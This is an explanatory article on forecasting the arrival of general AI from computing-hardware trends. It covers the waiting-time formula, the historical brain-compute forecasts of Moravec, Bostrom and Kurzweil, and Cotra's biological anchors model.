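# Forecasting general AI from hardware trends, and whether its arrival date can be known

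## What does a forecast of general AI have to estimate?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks. People have tried to predict when it will arrive for over fifty years, and many have reasoned from hardware. They measure how fast computing power is growing, estimate how much a general AI would need, and work out the year when computing power will reach that amount. People in the field call the result a timeline.

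Published forecasts of general AI range from next year to the next century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about technology, but a surprising amount comes from forecasters predicting the arrival of different kinds of machine.

### Which machine?

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defined it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The survey also asked about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of that by 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting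 and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, treat the 69-year gap as an effect of framing. That seems right, since occupations are made up of tasks and the two questions therefore describe nearly the same technology.

An earlier definition of HLMI set a lower bar. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Definitions of AGI vary as widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sets the bar at the 99th percentile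 of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

By a low enough standard, general AI already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current large language models qualify as AGI. As Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarises their argument, a machine should be held to the same standard as a person. No individual masters every field or avoids every error, so general intelligence cannot require either. It requires competence across many domains, and on their account the models have this up to the level of expert problem-solving, though not of revolutionary discovery. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived. He gave no definition or test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points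 out, and the field has no generally accepted test.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects: it is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Those effects can come long after the capability. Sarma and colleagues cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first factories adopted electric power. Software spreads faster than wiring, so the lag for AI may be much shorter. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

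Some of the most quoted recent dates are for a milestone that none of these terms describes. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Roughly, this means a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system would not need to be able to cut hair or fix a boiler, as HLMI in the strict sense would.

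### Counting computation

Once the target is fixed, a hardware forecaster needs a unit of computation. The usual one is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Adding up a receipt with twenty-one prices takes twenty operations. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so a shopper who adds one price every five seconds works at 0.2 FLOP/s. Writers often confuse FLOP, an amount of computation, with FLOP/s, a rate.

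Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A laptop that performs 100 billion of these a second performs about 9 quadrillion in a day. Running ten such laptops for just under two and a half hours gives the same training compute.

Price-performance is the computing power a dollar buys. If a $1,000 computer does a trillion operations a second this year and next year's model does 1.4 trillion for the same money, price-performance has risen by 40%.

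A forecast has to account for better methods as well as better machines. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, finding a name in a 1,000-page phone book can take up to 1,000 looks if you search page by page, but only about ten if you open the book in the middle, rule out the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat this with the remaining pages.

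Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a developer doubles its training compute, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third, its effective compute is six times as large.

### The waiting time

Hardware forecasts differ a great deal in their detail and hardly at all in their skeleton. Call today's supply of compute S. Depending on the forecast, S may be the size of the largest training run or what a fixed budget buys. It grows by a factor g each year, so after t years it has reached S × g^t. Call the requirement R, the amount that the forecaster supposes is enough for the AI in question. The forecast date is the moment when supply meets requirement:

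S × g^t = R

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the waiting time:

**t = log(R/S) / log(g)**

Suppose that R is 1,000 times S and that supply doubles every year. The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 2 is about 0.3, so the wait is 3 divided by 0.3, or about ten years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, which confirms the answer.

If the true requirement is k times the forecaster's estimate R, the wait becomes log(kR/S) / log(g). Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, this equals the old wait plus log(k) / log(g). The error rule is therefore that being wrong about R by a factor k shifts the date by log(k) / log(g) years, whatever the values of S and R. In the example, a requirement ten times larger delays the date by 3.3 years, and one a thousand times larger moves it from ten years away to twenty.

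| Error in R | Shift if supply grows 1.4-fold a year | Shift if it doubles every year | Shift if it quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.8 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 times | 21 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 41 years | 20 years | 10 years |

This tolerance of error is a large part of the method's appeal. A thousandfold mistake would ruin most calculations, but when growth is fast it shifts the forecast by only a few years. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which puts it at the end of the table where errors shift the date least. They also warn that modest changes in assumptions about the brain's efficiency can move a forecast by decades. Under the rule, shifting a date by twenty years takes an error of a factor of about 800 if supply grows 1.4-fold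 a year, and about a trillion if it quadruples each year. So the warning applies where growth is slow, or where the forecaster expects it to slow down before the target, and even there the change must be large. Estimates of the brain's computing power do, however, differ by several factors of ten.

An error in the growth rate g has a different effect, because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally. Crossing a thousandfold gap takes five years if supply quadruples annually, ten if it doubles and more than twenty if it grows 1.4-fold. A millionfold gap takes twice as long in each case, so the same small error in g shifts the arrival date by more years when the target is further off.

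The arithmetic works for any quantity that grows by a steady factor. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) applied their model to the task time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Their milestone was an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he required for this milestone from three years to one, at 80% success, and shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new pace. His central date moved forward by well over a year, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The faster doubling and new data on recent models presumably account for the rest of the change.

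### Reading a spread of dates

Nobody knows R exactly, so a timeline should be a probability distribution that gives the chance that the AI will have arrived by each year. The error rule converts uncertainty about R into a spread of dates. For example, a forecaster might be sure that supply will double every year, and think it 10% likely that ten times today's compute will be enough, 50% likely that a thousand times will be, and 90% likely that a million times will be. She would then give the AI a 10% chance of arriving within about three years, a 50% chance within about ten, and a 90% chance within about twenty.

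Her median is ten years, meaning she thinks general AI is as likely as not to arrive by then. Her 80% interval runs from three years to twenty. She gives a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 90% chance that it arrives within twenty, which leaves one chance in five that it falls outside the interval.

A single date, such as "AI in ten years", is a poor summary of a forecast. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord at Forethought, describes a forecast in which Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at the level of top experts was 2028, though he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Anyone who had heard only "2028" would have missed that he thought such AI probably wouldn't arrive by then. Kokotajlo has since shortened his timelines.

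Some medians are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought such agreement 80% likely. Multiplying that by the 50% chance implied by a median gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median is later.

### What the formula takes for granted

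The waiting time depends on growth continuing at the rate g, but growth can slow or speed up. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. If the supply in the worked example also grew twice as fast, and kept doing so, the ten-year wait would become five. Lifland and colleagues give METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, which would make the wait anywhere from about three to nearly eight years. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

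A forecaster must also choose which growth trend to extend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the length of real research tasks AI can handle is growing much more slowly than benchmark trends imply. If he is right, a forecast built on those benchmarks overestimates g for the ability that matters.

The formula also assumes that R exists, meaning that some amount of compute would be enough if methods keep improving along familiar lines, without a fundamentally new idea. Sarma and colleagues call whether this is true arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Those who accept the assumption point out that performance has improved predictably with compute and data over several orders of magnitude, and they see no principled reason for that to stop at any particular scale. Critics such as the computer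 scientist Yann LeCun answer that language models lack a working model of the world and the capacity to plan, and that more compute and data will not give them either. Some critics also doubt that present systems could invent the designs that would replace them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a missing idea. AI models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. This improvement came from a change of method, so extending a compute trend would not have predicted when it would happen. How common such jumps are is debatable. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which apparent leaps became smooth gains once the researchers scored the answers on a finer scale. Shah and colleagues base their safety plans on the assumption that general capabilities will not leap while inputs such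 as compute grow gradually.

If general AI requires an idea that no one has had yet, it can arrive only once both the idea and the compute exist. The formula then gives only the earliest possible date, because there is no growth rate from which to predict when someone will have the idea. A forecaster can reply that measures of algorithmic progress already include new ideas, and that this progress has been steady enough to extrapolate. That reply is fair for improvements of the usual kind, but it does not show that such improvements will overcome the remaining obstacles.

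In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set a required level of effective compute for their automated coder, which they first derived from time horizons, although they admit that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to that milestone, or whether any finite one would. The dispute over whether the arrival date can be known depends largely on the assumption that some finite level of compute is enough. The error rule can express the date's uncertainty in years only for someone who accepts this assumption, because without it there is no value of R to put into the formula.

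## How did forecasters turn faster chips into a date?

The human brain is the one undisputed example of general intelligence, so early forecasters used its computing capacity as their requirement and worked out when a machine with that capacity would be affordable. Anyone can check that date against hardware prices. Some forecasters did not distinguish it from the date when such a machine would think like a person.

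### Good's guesses and Moravec's budgets

The mathematician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, supposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton, which people could educate, would cost slightly more. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

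Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced how Good's date moved. In 1959 Good expected a really useful artificial brain in about 20 years. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and used that history as a basis for prediction. He now expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, around 1994, plus or minus ten years, a range that ended in 2004. His estimated wait had grown from about 20 years to about 24.

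Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford, replaced the guess with a calculation. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he assumed that a human nervous system has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second. That gives 40 trillion bits a second, which he put at about a million times the capacity of the PDP-10, a mainframe common in AI laboratories. A machine slightly weaker than a PDP-10 cost $1,000 in 1976, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars.

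The price of an electronic function had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected cheap microprocessors to bring a hundredfold fall in the next five years, followed by the usual tenfold fall in the five after that. On this forecast, a million dollars would buy computing power equal to a brain's by 1986. At the usual rate, the same thousandfold fall would have taken until 1991.

Few others were making such forecasts. The collection that Muehlhauser examined includes only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Two were Moravec's, and all three were based on extrapolations of computing power.

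Moravec then moved his predicted date later. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations a second and expected a $10,000 computer to match it by about 2020 or 2030, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he raised the estimate to 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in the 2020s.

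A smaller assumed budget explains more of this slide than new thinking about the brain does. A PDP-10 ran at about a million instructions a second, so Moravec's 1976 forecast required roughly a million instructions a second per dollar. His 1998 forecast required 100 billion, a hundred thousand times as much. His larger estimate of the brain's computing power accounts for a factor of 100, and his cut in the budget from a million dollars to a thousand accounts for the other factor of 1,000. The cut reflected a judgement about customers. He thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when real people were plentiful and cheap.

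### Two dates instead of one

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when the world's fastest supercomputer, whatever its price, would match the processing power of a human brain. He started from 1.5 trillion operations a second in December 1997 and assumed that speed would double every 12 to 18 months. He got 2004 to 2008 using a low estimate of the brain's processing power, and 2015 to 2024 using a high one. He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such machines.

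He estimated the timeline for the software separately. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years, until 2012, to understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to copy them. The paper set out a case for expecting superintelligence, an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field, by about 2033. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had described one side of the argument and thought superintelligence was less than 50% likely by 2033.

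In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil also gave two dates. He estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed around 2020 and a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowered the brain estimate to 10^16, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the 2029 date.

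| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Growth assumed | Date for the hardware | Date for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | about 10^12 | thousandfold in ten years | 1986, for $1 million | no separate date |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | doubling every 12 months | 2020s, for $1,000 | about 2050 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | doubling every 12 to 18 months | 2004 to 2024, in a supercomputer | under 50% by 2033 |
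| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | doubling every 12 months, and speeding up | about 2020, for $1,000 | 2029 |

### Moore's law as a premise

These dates all depend on what people loosely call Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Forecasters usually need price-performance (computing power per dollar) rather than density, and Bostrom suggested restating the law in those terms. Density and speed had risen together until then, but he saw that they could stop doing so.

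Forecasters justified extending the trend by pointing to its record. In the mid-1970s experienced engineers warned that chips with 3-micrometre features were close to the limit, but Moravec points out that progress then sped up. Kurzweil, in *Turing's Prophecy*, traces a doubling every 18 months back through vacuum tubes and relays to the card machines of the 1890 census. If that is right, the trend can outlast any one technology.

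Moravec's figures support a long trend, though not a constant one. He estimates that computing per dollar grew a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two. A forecaster in 1998 therefore had to decide whether to extend the latest pace, the average pace or the acceleration. Bostrom trusted Moore's law to hold for about fifteen years. Beyond that, he argued, one can only ask what is physically feasible, and one cannot infer from a machine's feasibility when somebody will build it.

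### What is a neuron worth?

Moravec based his 1998 brain estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second.

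The last step assumes that brain tissue does as much computing as the same volume of retina. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons instead. His 1998 figures put 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, so scaling by neurons would multiply the retina estimate by only 1,000 and give 10^12. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

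He also offered chess as support. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a computer running 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brainpower to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one hundredth might have sounded just as plausible.

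Other forecasters counted the brain's parts. Bostrom multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons) per neuron, 100 signals per second across each synapse and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the product, 2.5 × 10^17, to 10^17. Kurzweil used the same method but assumed a fifth as many synapses and did not multiply by bits. Moravec's 1976 count left out synapses.

The disagreement is easier to see for a single neuron. Moravec's 1998 estimate works out to 1,000 operations a second per neuron, and Bostrom's high estimate to a million. Bostrom also calculated that simulating a whole brain in the biological detail attempted by Blue Brain, a project begun in 2005, would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, or 200 million per neuron. The highest figure covers imitating the cell's electrical workings, while the lowest assumes an efficient program that does the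 job of a thousand neurons at once. Nobody knows how much of the detail matters to thought. Bostrom suspected that much of it does not, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together before their signal stands out from the noise. He also allowed that the exact timing of signals might matter, which could raise his figure tenfold.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He found it plausible, based on the brain's mechanisms, that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough. He gave less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina, partly because it may be unlike the rest of the brain. He also looked for an upper limit based on energy. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how much computing it can do. That limit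 is very high, because the brain is only about a hundred-millionth as efficient as physics allows, according to a 1976 calculation by Moravec.

Carlsmith thought that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. He stressed that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. His methods are better at showing that an amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary, because an efficient program doesn't have to work the way a brain does.

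### Working out the date

By Moravec's figures, $1,000 bought a computer in 1990 that ran a million instructions a second. His target of 10^14 instructions a second was 100 million times as fast, or 26.6 doublings away. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, a $1,000 computer reaches the target in 2017. If it doubles every 18 months, the pace of the 1980s, a $1,000 computer gets there in 2030. His own forecast, the 2020s, falls between those dates.

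The same sum with other inputs gives these dates:

| Brain estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (retina scaled by neurons) | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | 2017 | 2030 | 2043 |
| 10^16 (a hundred times larger) | 2023 | 2040 | 2056 |

If matching the brain takes a hundred times more computing power than estimated, hardware must double another 6.6 times, which takes less than seven years at the fastest pace and about thirteen at the slowest. Slowing the doubling from one year to two delays Moravec's date by nearly 27 years, even if he was exactly right about the brain. When hardware has this far to go, a plausible error in the growth rate shifts the date more than a hundredfold error in the brain estimate.

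Very different inputs can also lead to the same date. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, assumed that a brain-equivalent machine then cost $10 million and that computing power per dollar would double every four years. Ten doublings bring the price to about $10,000 in 2025, which is close to what Moravec expected in 1988. But by Moravec's figures, a brain-equivalent machine would have cost around $100 billion in the mid-1980s, because it would have taken ten million workstations at $10,000 each. The two men's starting prices differed by a factor of ten thousand, yet they arrived at nearly the same year, so agreement between forecasts of this kind is weak evidence that either is right.

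### Did the hardware arrive?

The computing power Bostrom forecast arrived roughly on time. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, within his first window. By 2020, Japan's Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, had passed his high estimate with about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Moravec's $1,000 machine took longer. In 2020, by Carlsmith's figures, an Nvidia V100 processor provided 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5080 graphics card at a list price of $999. Its peak speed is about 56 trillion FLOP/s in standard arithmetic, just over half of Moravec's target, and it exceeds the target in the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. From the $1,000 computer of 1990 to this card, computing power per dollar doubled about every 16 months.

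The comparison makes the card look better than it is, because the card reaches its peak speed only when it can do thousands of calculations at once, and it needs a computer around it. Moravec also thought that a brain-equivalent machine would need 100 million megabytes of memory, and the card has about 16,000. By his standard, $1,000 bought enough speed in 2025 but far too little memory. Kurzweil's hardware date was too early even for speed. At the V100's price, his 2 × 10^16 calculations a second would have cost about $2 million in 2020.

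### The missing program

A fast computer still needs a program, and critics had raised this objection before Moravec published his first date. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued that even if we had as many circuit elements as he believed the brain had neurons, "we would, by no means, know how to connect them up" (quoted by Muehlhauser).

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, replied to the 1976 essay in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He wrote that the field's current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also thought that existing computers could reach that level if someone programmed them well enough. If he was right on both counts, knowing when hardware will match the brain doesn't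 tell us when AI will reach human-level intelligence. He granted that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

McCarthy's best argument was about vision. A slow computer can do anything a fast one can, given enough time and memory. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 should have been able to process one picture as thoroughly as the human visual system in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy reasoned that if Moravec had lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate the solution.

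Moravec's essay already contained part of an answer. A researcher can wait two days for a finished program to run once, but not for each of the thousands of programs they may have to try to find one that works. He argued that more computing power would let researchers test and compare schemes that were then impractical. By 1998 he had examples, including programs that read print. When ordinary computers ran at about 10 million instructions a second, these programs relied on hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 million, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples.

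He attributed the slow progress in between to the computers that AI researchers could afford. The price of computing fell enormously from 1960 to 1990, but these machines became cheaper instead of faster, and the researchers' programs ran at about a million instructions a second throughout. On this account, those thirty years did not test his claim.

Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, has since supported much of this reply. Its standard training method is backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to adjust the strength of each connection. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Developers now use it on networks with many billions of connections, in large part because they have more computing power and data. In 2012, the year Bostrom had guessed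 for the software, a network trained this way on graphics cards won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its designers did not have to wait for neuroscientists to work out how the brain learns. The most capable systems all use vastly more computing power than the computers of 1976 had, which counts against McCarthy's suggestion that those computers might be enough.

The critics were still right that matching the brain's speed would not produce the program. When Bostrom reported in 2005 that a supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate, he added that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Today's language models came many years later and depend on inventions such as the transformer, a network design from 2017, which nobody could have predicted from chip prices.

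The forecasts also counted only the computing needed to run a brain-like program, not the far larger amount needed for it to learn. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. At full speed, a machine with Moravec's 10^14 operations per second could classify 10,000 pictures a second but would need more than a day to train the network.

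In 1998 Moravec suggested that supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer would do the training, and that manufacturers would then copy the result into many robots. But copying undermines his reason for waiting until the machine costs $1,000, because a developer can spread the cost of training over every copy. By 2020, according to a paper Carlsmith quotes, training a leading system could cost $100 million. It is therefore more useful to ask when developers will be able to afford the training. Carlsmith wrote his report partly to help a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, estimate that.

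## How does the biological anchors model work?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft on transformative AI (TAI), Ajeya Cotra asked when a developer will be able to afford to train a "transformative model". She meant a single model that would have transformative effects once many copies were running, such as raising economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She took her estimate of the brain's computing power from Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy. The rest of her draft deals with how much compute it would take to train such a model and when anyone could pay for it.

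Her method is an algorithm with four steps:

1. Estimate, as a probability distribution, how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
2. For each later year, shift the whole distribution down to allow for algorithmic progress.
3. For the same year, multiply the most that anyone would spend on one training run by the compute that a dollar buys. This is the supply.
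4. Read off the share of the distribution that lies below the supply. That share is the chance that a transformative model is affordable by that year.

The fourth step uses the date when the training compute becomes affordable as an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report, defends this partly by noting that deep learning had to wait for enough compute. Training one enormous model is also an unusually brute-force approach. If a cleverer one exists, transformative AI could come sooner, so the estimated date is a soft upper limit.

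### From a brain to a training run

The first step takes most of the work. Cotra built her distribution from six biological anchors, which are estimates of the compute requirement based on biological quantities. She gave most of the weight to three of them, the neural-network anchors. These start from the brain's computing speed, for which her central estimate was 10^15 FLOP/s. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, since human designs would probably be less efficient than the brain. That makes 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", which is the time a model takes to process as much material as a person does in a second. For a model that reads text, that is three or four words.

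She then estimated the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Neural networks in 2020 typically performed between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they processed an input, and a model working at human speed might process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs every second. She settled on about 30 operations per parameter per second. A model that performs 10^16 operations per second would then have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

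Larger networks need more training data. From theory and from experiments on existing networks, Cotra estimated that the number of training signals grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. Her formula for the requirement is:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8**

F is the number of operations per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K is a constant of about 1,700. K × P^0.8 is the number of training signals the model needs. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how many subjective seconds the model has to run before the training process can detect whether a small change has made it better or worse.

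Training computation is proportional to H, the time between one feedback signal and the next, because the model has to run for that whole time. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback within a fraction of a subjective second. A model learning to run a company might have to run one for a year before anyone could judge how well it had done. If both need the same number of signals, the second takes tens of millions of times as much computation to train.

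Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She supposed it would need a brain between a bee's and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 operations a second, and that each signal would take an hour of play. The formula gives about 65 billion signals. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds and by 10^11 operations a second gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much to teach a computer to learn games.

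### How long is the task?

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. So she divided the range into three parts, each with its own anchor. The short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long from about 12 days to about 32 years. Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 32 seconds, nearly nine hours and one year.

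Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts with how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost any job. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning procedure that good by hand. She thought they would more likely have to train a model to be a good learner, which is called meta-learning. In people, natural selection produced that ability, using feedback from whole lives. Our ancestors' generations lasted months or years, so she took a horizon of that length as the default.

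There are several ways to train a model without waiting for long-term outcomes. A model can imitate human experts, whose behaviour already reflects long experience. People can reward sensible steps as they happen, as parents do with homework. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota, became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. Its excellent fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

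Real tasks mix skills with long and short horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. If only 1% of the training must consist of year-long episodes, the average is more than three and a half days. In another calculation, Cotra gave a fixed share of the training data to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remained to tasks ten times as long, and so on. Nobody had measured this share, and lowering it from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies the compute requirement by about 150,000.

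### A childhood, a genome and the whole of evolution

The other three anchors are quite different. Under the lifetime anchor, training a model takes about as much computing as a brain does while it grows up. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 10^24 in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, in part because networks need far more experience than children do. By her count, AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, had practised for 10,000 human lifetimes.

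Even then, the lifetime anchor implied a good chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model for the price of an ordinary research project. She considered this strong evidence against the anchor, because rich companies had strong reasons to train such a model and none had done so. She therefore ruled out any requirement below the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar and gave less weight to requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and raised the lifetime median to 10^28 FLOP.

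The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a horizon of years, but it assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than every possible wiring of a brain. Cotra was sceptical and gave the example of a model that learns video games quickly. Because a mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, the anchor implies that such a model would have cost less than $3 million to train, but people had tried and failed to make one.

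The evolution anchor counts the computing done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the typical animal over that time was something like a nematode, a tiny worm that performs perhaps 10,000 operations a second, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any moment. That comes to 10^41 operations over 10^16 seconds. Copying the whole process would be wasteful, because natural populations are much larger than a search for intelligence needs and survival depends heavily on luck.

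| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement with 2020 methods, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing done by one brain up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's speed, signals seconds or minutes apart | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, size of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's speed, signals hours or days apart | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
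| Long horizon | Brain's speed, signals months or years apart | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computing done by all animals' nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough, in which case the model assumes transformative AI doesn't arrive this century. Cotra presented the weights as judgements. She thought someone could defend raising the 10% to 25%, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

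### What can the largest buyer afford?

The supply of computing power depends on prices and spending, and the amount required falls as methods improve. Cotra spent much less time on these trends than on the anchors and invited readers to put in their own numbers. In Epoch AI's list of her main assumptions, the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, down to a floor that differs between anchors. This is slower progress than researchers had measured in image recognition, because people can work directly towards a better score on an existing test but not towards a machine that doesn't exist yet. She also assumes that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling about a millionfold.

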